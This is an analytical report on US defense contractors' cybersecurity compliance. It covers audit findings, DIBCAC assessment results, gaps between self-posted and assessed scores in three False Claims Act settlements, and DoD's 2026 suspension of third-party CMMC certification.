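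The auditors then narrowed the recommendation, saying no new rule was necessary because the assessment methodology already allowed contracting officers to ask for a Medium or High Assessment. Scores belong to systems rather than contracts, so a score posted for new work could also cover the old work, but this only gave DoD more self-assessments.

The DoD Office of Inspector General reported in its later review that the recommendations concerning Contractors B, C and I were still open in October 2023, after 586 days. Nearly six years after the deadline, the auditors still lacked proof that B and C had fully adopted multifactor authentication.

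### Five audits and five fraud investigations

That 2023 review, a special report on common weaknesses, draws on five audits and five fraud investigations. Three of the audits are the 2018, 2019 and 2022 ones. The other two covered DoD's artificial intelligence projects (2020), with two contractors assessed, and its CUI program (2023), with three. Together, the five audits include 32 assessments of 29 companies, because three companies were assessed more than once. Since 27 of the 32 assessments come from the three larger audits, treating the special report as separate confirmation of those audits would mostly count the same contractors twice.

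The fraud investigations provide new evidence. In October 2021 the Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the False Claims Act against contractors that knowingly misstate their cybersecurity. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 for each false claim. From 2022 the Inspector General's staff supported these investigations by reviewing five contractors' security plans and policies, incident reports and assessments by outside firms. All five had failed to find or fix vulnerabilities in time. Four fell short on reviewing activity logs, scanning for malicious code, handling incidents, detecting unauthorized changes to their systems and controlling access. Three had left inactive accounts open, and two did not enforce strong passwords.

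These cases cannot show how common such failures are, because investigators open them after a whistleblower's complaint, a referral or a reported incident, and so start with companies that someone already suspects. The five investigations were still under way in October 2023. The Inspector General's staff named no contractor and did not publish what any of the five had claimed, so their review does not show whether any had lied.

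The review also gives a misleading figure for unfinished work. It lists 24 of 116 recommendations, or 21 percent, as open. But 14 of those 24 come from the 2023 audit of the CUI program, which contributed only one recommendation to the 116. Most of the 14 concern document markings and staff training.

### Whether contractors improved

The special report's summary counts the audits in which a weakness appeared, so an audit in which one contractor failed counts as much as one in which every contractor failed. Counting the contractors that failed is more informative.

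| Weakness | 2018 audit (of 7) | 2019 audit (of 10) | 2022 audit (of 10) | Fraud cases (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication missing or partial | 5 | 9 | 4 | – |
| Vulnerabilities not found or not fixed in time | 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| CUI unprotected on removable media | 5 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Activity logs not kept or reviewed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak physical security | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |
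| Inactive accounts left open | – | – | 4 | 3 |

A dash means the auditors reported no count, not that they found no problem. The 2019 audit assessed ten contractors but examined the networks of only nine. Its column includes two contractors that added multifactor authentication during the audit and two that did not scan for vulnerabilities. The physical security figure for the fraud cases also covers access to networks.

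The research contractors did clearly better on authentication and vulnerabilities. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if all three audits had sampled at random from one population, but they did not. The auditors picked many of the missile defense contractors because of past incidents, tested them before the deadline, and visited them in person. The 2022 group did different work, and its auditors saw what contractors showed them on a screen. Some improvement between 2017 and 2021 is plausible because contractors had more time and, by 2021, a score to post, but these figures cannot establish it. Results for removable media changed little. The fraud cases cannot show a trend because of how investigators came to them.

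Following the same companies over time would be better evidence, but the audits allow that for only two, Company H and Company I. Of these, only Company I had nearly finished adding multifactor authentication by early 2019.

### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

No later review by the Inspector General or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, appears to have checked posted scores against contractors' systems. A 2025 Inspector General audit, described in Reuters' *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*, examined how DoD authorizes third-party assessors.

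GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) drew on DoD's plans for CMMC and interviews with officials and industry representatives, but did not include tests of any contractor's network. GAO judged that the plans covered six of the seven elements of a complete strategy. DoD had not worked out how to handle factors outside its control, such as a shortage of private assessors or small firms leaving defense work because of the cost. Officials said they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary, but GAO objected that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose of verifying contractors' security. DoD accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these outside factors.

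GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports results from a government agency's security reviews of facilities cleared for classified work. In fiscal year 2025, the agency conducted more than 4,600 reviews and recorded over 800 security violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities.

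## What the Pentagon's own assessment center found

The Inspector General's auditors tested some of the 110 requirements and did not calculate scores. DIBCAC assesses contractors against the whole standard and scores them, so its results are a better measure of their overall compliance. In 2022 its head, John Ellis, said that only about a quarter of the companies it had assessed met the standard.

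DIBCAC is part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which had been checking contractors' cybersecurity contract by contract since 2016. In June 2019, a few volunteers on 120-day assignments set up the center to assess whole companies instead (Tremblay, 2019, *Building a cybersecurity assessment capability*). The agency planned for a staff of 274. The center had 40 assessors by November 2020 (Friedman, 2020, *DCMA to allow updates on scores for contractor cyber regime compliance*).

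### How an assessment runs

DIBCAC started with the biggest companies. King, the center's first director, writes in *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC* that the first 16 assessments found strong cybersecurity programs that went beyond the minimum. In October 2019 the center turned to mid-sized and small companies, including some very small ones that supply highly technical goods or services. Friedman calls the assessments of this period voluntary. DoD expected to assess a company about every three years, unless a program's importance or risk called for a different interval.

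According to Mason and Salmon, DIBCAC sets a tentative date for a High Assessment, the most thorough kind, about 90 days ahead and confirms it 45 days ahead. It agrees with the company on which system to examine, asks for documents, and holds a planning meeting three to four weeks before the visit. The company also submits its own score in advance. This schedule gives the company weeks to correct that score, or the system, before an assessor looks at either.

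The assessors compare the security plan with a NIST guide that breaks each requirement into smaller objectives. They then interview staff and ask for evidence. If the plan says that everyone logs in with a second factor, an assessor might ask who is exempt, look at the settings that enforce the rule, and watch an employee log in. Nick DelRosso, DIBCAC's current director, told Federal News Network (2026) that when assessors don't know a product, they start from the objectives and use discussion or a demonstration to work out how the product meets them.

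The team gives the company its score on site. The final report follows about 60 days later, after the company has had a chance to rebut findings, and the score then goes into SPRS. Once a company that scored below 110 has finished its plan of action, DIBCAC reviews the unmet requirements again and updates the score.

A contractor assessing itself is supposed to use the same NIST guide and point values as the Pentagon's assessment center. But nobody asks it for evidence, and it decides for itself whether a vague sentence in its security plan is good enough. Snodgrass (2022) wrote in *CMMC Update*, a consultant's newsletter, that many companies had posted a score without having a security plan at all, which the scoring rules do not allow.

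Assessors also make judgment calls. DelRosso wants a company to get the same assessment from an East Coast team as from a West Coast one. *DIBCAC training strengthens defense industrial base* (Szoke, 2026) describes a week of training meant to achieve that consistency. Neither article reports how often two teams would agree about the same company, so a difference of a few points between a posted and an assessed score may be weak evidence about the contractor.

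### One company in four

Ellis's figure is based on the 220 contractors that DoD had assessed over the previous three years, according to README's 2022 news article *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. Three-quarters of them had not implemented all the required controls and had to enter an agreement to fix the gaps, which leaves about 55 companies that met the standard. PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program* summarizes a panel at which Ellis gave the same 25 percent figure.

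In November 2022 David McKeown, DoD's acting principal deputy chief information officer, also said that DoD's assessments showed most vendors failing, according to GovExec's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities*. Because these were DoD's own assessments, his statement probably rests on the same evidence as Ellis's and is not a separate finding.

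README's article opens by saying that only one in four defense contractors can meet the standard, a claim that goes well beyond the data. DoD had assessed 220 of the about 80,000 companies that McKeown estimated held CUI, or fewer than three in every thousand. DoD said in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) that it had relied on contractors' representations and verified them "in some instances".

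### What contractors fail most often

*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, by two of the center's officials (Henderson and Spence, 2022), lists the ten requirements that assessors most often found unmet. The point values in the table come from DoD's scoring rules (2020).

| Rank | Requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FIPS-validated encryption (3.13.11) | 3 or 5 |
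| 2 | Multifactor authentication (3.5.3) | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | Identifying, reporting and correcting system flaws (3.14.1) | 5 |
| 4 | Periodic risk assessment (3.11.1) | 3 |
| 5 | Scanning for vulnerabilities (3.11.2) | 5 |
| 6 | Reviewing which events to log (3.3.3) | 1 |
| 7 | Alerts when logging fails (3.3.4) | 1 |
| 8 | Reviewing, analyzing and reporting on logs (3.3.5) | 5 |
| 9 | Testing the response to incidents (3.6.3) | 1 |
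| 10 | A baseline configuration for systems (3.4.1) | 5 |

A company that failed all ten but met everything else, and had plans of action for the gaps, would lose at most 36 points and score at least 74.

The first two have been at the top for years. Mason and Salmon put multifactor authentication first and validated encryption second in 2020, and in 2026 DelRosso said contractors struggle most with the same two. According to Etactics' *CyberAB September Town Hall*, a software company's notes on a September 2022 talk by DelRosso, these two accounted for only 12 percent of unmet findings and the other eight for 17 percent. The remaining 71 percent were spread across the other 100 requirements.

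Contractors often fail the multifactor authentication requirement because they think it applies only to people connecting from outside. DelRosso said it covers any network access, meaning any connection from the computer someone is using to another system. Contractor F in the 2019 audit had the same misunderstanding.

Encryption is harder to get right because a product can encrypt data well and still fail the requirement. An encryption algorithm such as AES is a published procedure. A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that carries out the procedure and handles the secret keys, and an error in it can expose the data even if the algorithm is sound. The federal program therefore tests modules as well as approving algorithms, and AES in an untested module does not meet the requirement.

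Even after a contractor buys a product with a validated module, an administrator may have to switch on "FIPS mode" before the product uses it. DelRosso advised contractors to test that change carefully because it can break other parts of the system. If a product has no such mode, the contractor has to replace it and depends on what its suppliers sell. A security update can also void a module's validation, but DIBCAC would rather contractors install the update than leave the system unpatched, and it can treat the lapse as a temporary deficiency.

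The rule applies only where contractors rely on encryption to protect CUI, typically once the information leaves their own systems, for example over the internet. Encryption used for other purposes inside a protected system does not need a validated module.

### What the 25 percent figure hides

A company whose only fault was an unvalidated encryption module would score 107 but still be among the three-quarters that failed, as would a company that scored −203. Meeting all 110 requirements is a strict standard. If a typical contractor had a 98.75 percent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, only a quarter of contractors would meet them all (0.9875¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.25), even though the average contractor would have just one or two gaps. Real gaps tend to occur together, since a company with no security staff will miss many requirements, but the example shows that one can learn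 little from a 25 percent pass rate about the companies that failed.

Smithers' *Webinar*, a certification company's summary of a DoD report, counts 883 unmet requirements in 117 High Assessments between 2019 and 2022. That is about 7.5 per assessment, so the average company met 102 or 103 of the 110 requirements. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by at most five points, so the average score must have been at least 72. Most of these companies were well short of perfect but far from having no security, although the average doesn't rule out a few very bad results.

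If both counts are right, at least 103 of Ellis's 220 companies did not have a High Assessment. Most of these probably had a Medium Assessment, in which assessors mainly read the security plan. Some companies may therefore have failed because they described their security badly.

DIBCAC did not choose companies at random, and most of what is known about its choices suggests that 25 percent is too high for contractors in general. If all of the first 16 large companies met every requirement, which King's praise does not quite establish, then 39 of the other 204 did, or 19 percent. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industry, according to GAO. The center also concentrated on companies that contract directly with DoD. It checked that they had ways of passing the requirements on to their subcontractors, but seldom looked at the subcontractors. On the other hand, it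 may have picked some companies because their work was risky or someone had doubts about them, and nobody outside DoD can tell how many.

Results from other groups of contractors vary widely depending on who is assessed. A private study from 2019, published in Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check*, covered companies that knew about DFARS 7012 and wanted to comply. None fully did. On average, they had implemented 39 percent of the requirements, according to slides from the study on Inside Cybersecurity. In a 2026 survey reported by MeriTalk, 63 percent of contractors that had been through a third-party assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all the surveyed contractors had hired outside help to prepare. Neither group is more representative of contractors as a whole than DIBCAC's 220.

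The figure is weakest as evidence that contractors made false claims. A contractor that posted a score of 60, and that DIBCAC then assessed at 60, would count as a failure even though it had told DoD the truth. Ellis also seems to have used a stricter test than DIBCAC's 2020 definition of "compliant", which accepted plans of action. Many of the companies that Ellis counted as agreeing to fix their gaps might have passed that earlier test.

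Still, the deadline for implementing all 110 requirements passed in 2017, and most of the companies DoD checked in the following years had not implemented them all. An official who took a bidder's promise to mean full implementation would usually have been wrong about these companies.

### Posted scores against assessed scores

Checking whether contractors exaggerated requires both their posted scores and DIBCAC's scores for the same companies. DIBCAC began collecting these on a larger scale in 2022, when it announced a round of Medium Assessments. *Show Me Your SSPs* (Ward, Brown and Regelbrugge, 2022), a law firm's alert, called this DoD's first large-scale effort to find out whether posted scores were accurate. DIBCAC planned to choose some companies with high scores and some with low ones, contact each on a Monday, and ask for its security plan by Friday.

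DelRosso presented the first results on 27 September 2022, at a public meeting of the body that accredits third-party assessors. Etactics recorded the averages for 16 companies. The companies had posted an average score of 56.125, and DIBCAC's assessors gave them an average of −57.75, nearly 114 points lower.

In their posted scores, the companies declared gaps worth about 54 points each on average, which takes at least ten or eleven unmet requirements. The assessors deducted about 168 points per company, which takes at least 33. So the contractors admitted to a substantial problem but, if the assessors were right, greatly understated it.

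The 114 points come from a sample of only 16, and two averages don't show whether most of the 16 were far off or a few were very far off. Because these were Medium Assessments, a company could also lose points for a security measure that worked but that its plan barely described. Some plans were plainly poor. Snodgrass reported in a later issue of the newsletter that Ellis told contractors they were not ready if their plan still contained the words "Insert name here". High Assessments would separate bad paperwork from bad security, but DIBCAC's presentation did not include a similar comparison for those.

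Contractors' behavior before the assessments is in some ways stronger evidence, because it doesn't rely on DIBCAC's judgment. Snodgrass reported that in the four months after the announcement, 156 contractors lowered their posted scores by more than 100 points. It is unlikely that 156 networks got that much worse just as DoD said it would start checking, so most of those contractors must have concluded that their earlier scores were wrong. One went from 110 to −203, the lowest score possible. A company with even basic security would be unlikely to score that low, so perhaps this one had never done a real assessment, or found that it had no security plan to assess.

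Neither account of the meeting gives the number of scores in the database, so it is unclear how common such corrections were. Some contractors also raised their scores considerably. DIBCAC's working explanation for the reductions was that companies had misunderstood the requirements. The numbers are equally consistent with companies having knowingly inflated their scores and then corrected them when they expected a check.

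Average posted scores had already been falling. In 2019 they were between 90 and 100, according to Etactics, and they declined as more companies reported. DIBCAC thought the early reporters had paid more attention to the requirements. If so, the decline reflects a change in who was reporting and doesn't show whether contractors were becoming more honest.

DoD appears never to have published the paired scores, either company by company or as a distribution. A few pairs have become public, such as that of the contractor LOGZONE. Under DoD's text of DFARS 7020, only DoD personnel and the company concerned may see a score, and DoD protects the supporting documents from High Assessments as CUI. But DoD should have well over a hundred pairs from its High Assessments, and it could release the differences without naming any company.

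## Three contractors whose posted scores were later checked

Fraud settlements have made public some of the score comparisons that DoD does not publish. Two contractors, LOGZONE and MORSECORP, received second scores more than 240 points below the ones they had posted. A third, the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), never received a second score, but the government alleged that its posted score was for a computer system that did not exist.

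All three cases arose under the False Claims Act and ended in settlements. A settlement generally resolves the government's allegations without a finding of liability, so much of the evidence here is one side's account, although MORSECORP admitted a list of facts. The act applies to "knowing" false claims. The Department of Justice's *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) against Georgia Tech explains that "knowing" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge, and that the government need not prove intent to defraud. An allegation that a contractor knowingly made false claims is therefore not necessarily an allegation that anyone lied.

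### LOGZONE: 110 and −170

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, managed inventory and facilities for the Navy's oceanographic command. According to its *Settlement Agreement* with the Department of Justice, the company posted a perfect score of 110 on 13 October 2021. DIBCAC completed a Medium Assessment on 2 February 2024 and scored the company at −170, 280 points lower.

Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026), a law firm's account, gives the same two months as the agreement but puts the assessment "less than four months" after the posting. The dates in the agreement are nearly 28 months apart. The firm probably overlooked the years, since 13 October to 2 February is a little under four months within a single winter. The perfect score of 110 stayed on record long enough for the Navy to award LOGZONE a second contract in November 2022, whereas a four-month gap would mean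 that DoD caught the error almost at once. The first contract, awarded by the Navy in March 2021, also contained the clause requiring a posted score, but the agreement mentions no score before October.

A score of −170 means that LOGZONE met at most 33 of the 109 scored requirements and fell short on at least 76. The requirements carry 313 points in all, of which LOGZONE lost 110 − (−170) = 280 and kept 33. Each requirement is worth at least one point, so LOGZONE could have met 33 only if all of them were one-point requirements, in which case it missed every requirement that DoD weights more heavily. If it earned its points on the heavier ones instead, it may have met as few as seven (six worth five points and one worth three).

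Because this was a Medium Assessment, −170 is an uncertain measure of the network: LOGZONE may have met some of the 76 requirements but described them badly in its security plan. The 110 is harder to excuse, because a contractor's own Basic Assessment is also supposed to review the plan, and a plan that left out most of the requirements should not have received full marks. A decline in security between the two dates probably doesn't explain the gap, since LOGZONE would have had to go from meeting every requirement to missing at least 76 in 28 months.

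The agreement alleges that LOGZONE billed the Navy from May 2021 to March 2025 while knowing that it did not comply with DFARS 7012. It mentions the posted score of 110 only as background, and does not explain how LOGZONE arrived at the score or allege that the company knew it was false when posting it. The Department of Justice's public announcement, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*, opens with stronger language, describing a settlement of LOGZONE's "liability" for "knowingly failing to comply", but ends by stating that the claims are allegations only. LOGZONE neither admitted nor denied them in the agreement.

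The billing period also extends 13 months past DIBCAC's assessment, so a score near the bottom of the range evidently did not end the contract quickly.

### MORSECORP: 104 and −142

The second score in this case came from a consultant whom the company had hired. MORSECORP, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held contracts with the Army and the Air Force. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company gives this sequence:

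| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2021 | MORSECORP posts a score of 104 |
| 2 May 2022 | It hires a consultant to look for gaps in its security |
| 27 July 2022 | The consultant reports a score of −142 |
| 19 January 2023 | A whistleblower sues |
| 9 March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about MORSECORP's cybersecurity |
| 15 June 2023 | MORSECORP posts a new score of 57 |
| October 2023 | It posts 82 |
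| May 2024 | It posts 110 |

MORSECORP's score of 104 stayed on record for nearly 29 months. For the last ten and a half of those months, the company had a professional opinion that the correct score was 246 points lower. It left the score unchanged for more than seven months before the subpoena arrived and for another three months afterwards.

The agreement leaves open whether anyone at MORSECORP knew in January 2021 that the score of 104 was wrong. The company admitted that until 21 January 2021 it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. It posted the score that same day, which suggests that it scored a plan it had only just finished. A rushed, ignorant or dishonest self-assessment could have produced 104. After July 2022, the company could no longer claim that it didn't know the score was wrong.

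The consultant said that MORSECORP had implemented about 22 percent of the requirements, or roughly 24 of the 110. This percentage is more informative than the score of −142, because a company with that score has kept 61 of 313 points and could have met as many as 53 requirements if most of them were worth one point. MORSECORP had partly implemented some of the other requirements, but the scoring rules seldom give credit for partial implementation.

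The consultant also proposed 72 plans of action, of which 13 called for technical work, 28 for documentation and 31 for both. More than a third therefore required only documentation. A company can lose points for a good procedure that it follows but hasn't written down, so a score of −142 can make its network look less secure than it is. But the other 44 plans all involved technical work, which is a lot for a company that had reported losing only six points.

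MORSECORP admitted that from January 2018 to September 2022 it used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the government's security baseline for cloud services. This failure would not necessarily have shown up in any score, because DFARS 7012 imposes that duty separately from the 110 requirements.

The scoring rules don't require a contractor to wait until its score is respectable before reporting it, and during the delay anyone at DoD who looked up MORSECORP would have found a score of 104. The company may have wanted to fix the gaps before reporting a new number. It had looked for the problems itself, and the rise in its score from −142 to 57 in less than eleven months suggests that it acted on what it found. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*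 identifies the whistleblower as Kevin Berich, the company's head of security.

### Georgia Tech: 98 for a model campus

On 3 December 2020, three days after scores became a condition of award, Georgia Tech posted a 98. DoD's records listed the scope as "enterprise", named a campus security plan dated 30 November, and gave the end of 2021 as the date for closing the remaining gaps. The entry looked credible, and in it the university acknowledged 12 points' worth of unmet requirements.

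The Department of Justice alleged that Georgia Tech's campus had hundreds of independent computer systems, with at least one in nearly every research lab, and no single system that the score could describe. The university's compliance staff had scored a model plan they wrote to show how a lab could meet most of the requirements by using all of Georgia Tech's standard security tools. The employee who drafted the plan agreed under oath that "this is not a scoring of an actual IT system". The head of the compliance team, who helped post the score, testified that they had assessed a "fictitious environment". The official who approved the labs' real plans could not think of one that had followed the model completely.

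The lawsuit centered on the Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defense research for the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The lab had no security plan until February 2020, more than three years after it began work on its Air Force contract. It did not require antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. Its director had called that requirement "a nonstarter" but relented within days when the university stopped billing for the contract.

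Georgia Tech never calculated a score for this lab, so the posted 98 can't be compared with the lab's own score. The missing antivirus protection breached three requirements worth five, five and three points, which would have limited the lab to 97 at most, one point below the posted score. The lab may have had many other gaps, and its true score could have been far lower, but the government's case did not depend on that. The posted 98 was a score for something other than this lab, and that would have been true even if an assessor had also given the lab a 98.

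### How a boundary can empty a score

A score applies only to the computers inside the security plan's boundary. If the allegations are right, Georgia Tech's campus plan had no actual computers inside its boundary. The Astrolavos Lab's own plan covered the servers and a laptop belonging to the director, but left out most of the desktops and laptops that researchers used to log in to those servers. The plan's author testified that someone who takes control of a researcher's laptop can see whatever the researcher sees on the server. The lab's head of IT conceded that leaving those machines out "wasn't correct".

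A hypothetical lab has ten servers that meet all 110 requirements, and fifty laptops that connect to them and meet every requirement except the one for antivirus software. If the lab's plan covers only the servers, it scores 110. If the plan also covers the laptops, the lab loses 13 points for the missing antivirus software and scores 97, though its security is the same. A requirement generally counts as met only if the contractor meets it everywhere the plan covers, so leaving out a badly protected machine can raise the score and will rarely lower it.

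Contractors also have good reasons to draw narrow boundaries. DFARS 7012 applies to systems that process, store or transmit CUI, so a company can keep its CUI on a few well-protected machines and leave its payroll system out of the plan. This works if the excluded machines cannot reach the CUI. According to the complaint, the excluded machines at Astrolavos could. The score posted in SPRS is the same whether or not they can, so someone has to examine the network to find out.

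### The university's defense

Georgia Tech disputed that its lab needed a score at all. It argued that the work was fundamental research, which carries no restrictions on publication, and that it involved no CUI. In a statement quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, it said the government had publicized the findings itself and had told the university that the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions. It also said no data had leaked.

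According to *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Georgia Tech also argued in its motion to dismiss that it had not expressly certified compliance with the cybersecurity clauses when it asked for payment. It added that compliance could not have been essential to the bargain, because DoD never asked to verify the score and kept paying after it learned of the alleged failures.

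DARPA's contract with the lab gives the fundamental research argument some support. It was signed in October 2022 and originally covered only fundamental research, and the parties added work involving CUI a month later. The argument looks weaker for the older Air Force contract. The complaint quotes messages between lab staff about how to delete that contract's CUI from several servers, and an email from the director refusing to share slides without the government's permission. Georgia Tech never had to answer this evidence at a trial, and the complaint quotes only testimony the government chose.

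If Georgia Tech was right about CUI, it did not owe DoD a score for the lab, but it would still have posted a score for a model. The manager who oversaw the university's government contracts testified to having warned colleagues that officials would mistake the 98 for its overall score. DoD's failure to ask questions may be a good defense against a fraud claim, but it is also another case of DoD accepting a number without checking what it was based on.

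No court ruled on the allegations. The case went to mediation, and in September 2025 the university's contracting arm paid $875,000 to settle. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Georgia Tech, the contracting arm "strictly denies" the allegations. The university and its contracting arm had received more than $30 million under the two contracts, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the low payment might reflect the strength of the defense.

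### Who noticed, and after how long

| | LOGZONE | MORSECORP | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted score | 110 | 104 | 98 |
| Later score | −170, from DIBCAC | −142, from the company's consultant | None |
| Gap in points | 280 | 246 | Unknown |
| Who exposed it | DIBCAC | The company's head of security | Two members of the cybersecurity team |
| Time from posting to correction or check | Nearly 28 months | Nearly 29 months | No correction in three years, allegedly |
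| Kind of misstatement | A score far too high, for reasons unknown | A score far too high, left standing after the company learned of the problem | A score for a model instead of a working system, allegedly |
| Company's position | No admission or denial | Facts admitted | Allegations denied |

DoD discovered only one of the three discrepancies itself. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that no whistleblower or insider was involved at LOGZONE, where the case grew out of DIBCAC's assessment. In the other two cases, people inside the organization had the information long before the government did. MORSECORP's consultant reported its findings to the company. Staff at Georgia Tech knew what the score of 98 represented on the day they posted it, and the two whistleblowers sued 19 months later.

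Reading the security plan was enough to lower LOGZONE's score, but it might not have been enough at Georgia Tech. The campus plan described standard tools that would have met most of the requirements, so a DoD team reading it in a Medium Assessment could have reached a score close to 98. To find the problem, the team would have had to ask which computers the plan covered and then inspect them.

Like the Inspector General's fraud cases, these three cannot show how common misstatements are, and their gaps between posted and checked scores are probably larger than usual. A company that posts 104 when it should have posted 98 is an unlikely target for a fraud case, and whistleblowers gain most from large cases because they receive a share of the money. The MORSECORP whistleblower received $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6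 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. The two measurable gaps average 263 points, more than twice the average of 114 in DIBCAC's small group of 16 assessments. This selection would produce such a difference even if most contractors' scores were nearly right.

Julie Bracker, the lawyer for the Georgia Tech whistleblowers, told Report on Research Compliance in late 2025 that her firm had more than a dozen cybersecurity cases under seal and was investigating another dozen. More contractors are therefore under suspicion than have publicly settled.

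## The 2026 suspension of third-party certification

Fraud cases catch a few contractors, usually years after they posted the wrong score. DoD announced CMMC in 2019, according to the Federal Register, and meant it to catch wrong scores before companies won contracts. But on 13 July 2026, DoD suspended outside certification, four months before it was due to become mandatory for many contracts. The Justice Department had settled with LOGZONE only a month before the suspension. DoD also had its Inspector General's audits and DIBCAC's results, so its decision gives some idea of how much weight it gave that evidence.

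### Self-assessment with a pass mark

DoD planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, described in *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) by the think tank CSIS.

| Phase | Planned start | What it would add | Status after 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Certification by a third-party assessor for many contracts involving CUI | Suspended |
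| 3 | November 2027 | Level 3 assessments by DIBCAC | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

Level 1 has 15 requirements and is for companies that hold only contract information less sensitive than CUI. Level 2 uses the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and in Phase 1 a company with CUI assesses itself against them every three years. DoD offices could ask for outside certification early, and some did.

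Phase 1 is stricter than the rules before it. Contractors now have 180 days to finish a plan of action, whereas DFARS 7012 set no enforceable limit. The CMMC rule also requires a score of at least 88 from any company that still has unmet requirements. Under DFARS 7019, a contractor could post a 60 and remain eligible for an award. Now an honest 60 would disqualify it from a contract that requires Level 2, but it could still win the contract by wrongly posting 110. The 16 companies in DIBCAC's 2022 comparison had posted an average of 56, so the new minimum gives some contractors a stronger reason to inflate their scores.

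Phase 2 would have countered that temptation by requiring an assessor to examine a company's records, interview its staff and test selected security measures before the company could compete for a covered contract.

### Cost, capacity and lost suppliers

DoD gave its reasons in two memos. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026), a law firm's post, quotes a passage according to which "prohibitive compliance costs", "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" and complex timelines were driving away small businesses and new entrants. DoD also called the program "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand the supplier base quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). These reasons do not include a claim that contractors' self-assessments had become accurate. DoD left DFARS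 7012 and all 110 requirements in force, and suspended only the outside check on whether companies met them.

The argument from cost is weaker than it looks. DoD had estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first third-party assessment, with roughly $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to preparation, documentation and staff time. DoD assumed that the company already met the requirements, as its contracts had required since 2017. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that supports small firms, put the total cost at up to $594,000. CSIS points out that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard. If both estimates are right, the assessment accounts for about a sixth of the total and the assessor's fee for about a twentieth.

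On paper, the suspension saves contractors only that sixth. But it may save some of them much more, because a company that has not met the requirements can put off the work for as long as nobody checks. The largest savings go to companies whose self-assessments are wrong. DoD's fear of losing suppliers also suggests widespread noncompliance. The assessment fee alone could drive away some small firms, but inspections would drive away a large part of the supplier base only if many suppliers were far from compliant.

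Industry responses support the distinction between the two costs. *CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, summarizes two Federal News Network reports from late October. The first drew on DoD's internal summaries of 997 responses to its request for information, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over what needed protecting. Some also cited the cost of outside assessment.

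Some of small firms' grievances are specific to certification. A company seeking its first defense contract would have to pay for an assessment before it could compete, and DoD would not promise to reimburse the cost of later assessments. Large contractors also demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that had no CUI, in case they needed to share some later. When DoD officials visited the small Virginia manufacturer that Callye Keen runs, Keen described choosing each year between equipment, a robot, another engineer and compliance (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026).

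The shortage of assessors is a better reason for delay. The SBA counted roughly 100 approved assessment firms for more than 120,000 small businesses. In late 2025 there were 92 firms and 633 certified individual assessors. By August 2026 there were over 110 firms and over 1,100 individual assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the firms.

That growth was fast, but full coverage would need far more people. DoD estimated in 2022 that about 80,000 companies held CUI. If all of them needed a certificate every three years, assessors would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year. The rules require at least three certified assessors for each one, so 1,100 people could form at most 366 teams, and each team would have to complete about 73 a year. A DIBCAC visit takes most of a week, not counting preparation and the report.

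Not every company with CUI would have needed outside certification. DoD planned to extend the requirement gradually until late 2028, and The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by then. The numbers support a slower or narrower start to Phase 2, but they don't show that DoD had to suspend certification altogether.

### From memo to class deviation

The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* (2026) set out how DoD's program offices were to carry out the suspension. They could require only self-assessments under CMMC. They had to have certification requirements removed from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change. DoD also stopped granting waivers because they were no longer needed.

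The procedures suspended DIBCAC's Level 3 assessments as well. DoD can still send its own assessors to a contractor, and it promised "select Government-led assessments" during the suspension, but most contractors are unlikely to be assessed. DIBCAC assessed 220 companies in the three years before Ellis reported its results in 2022, and at that pace it would need more than a thousand years to assess 80,000 contractors.

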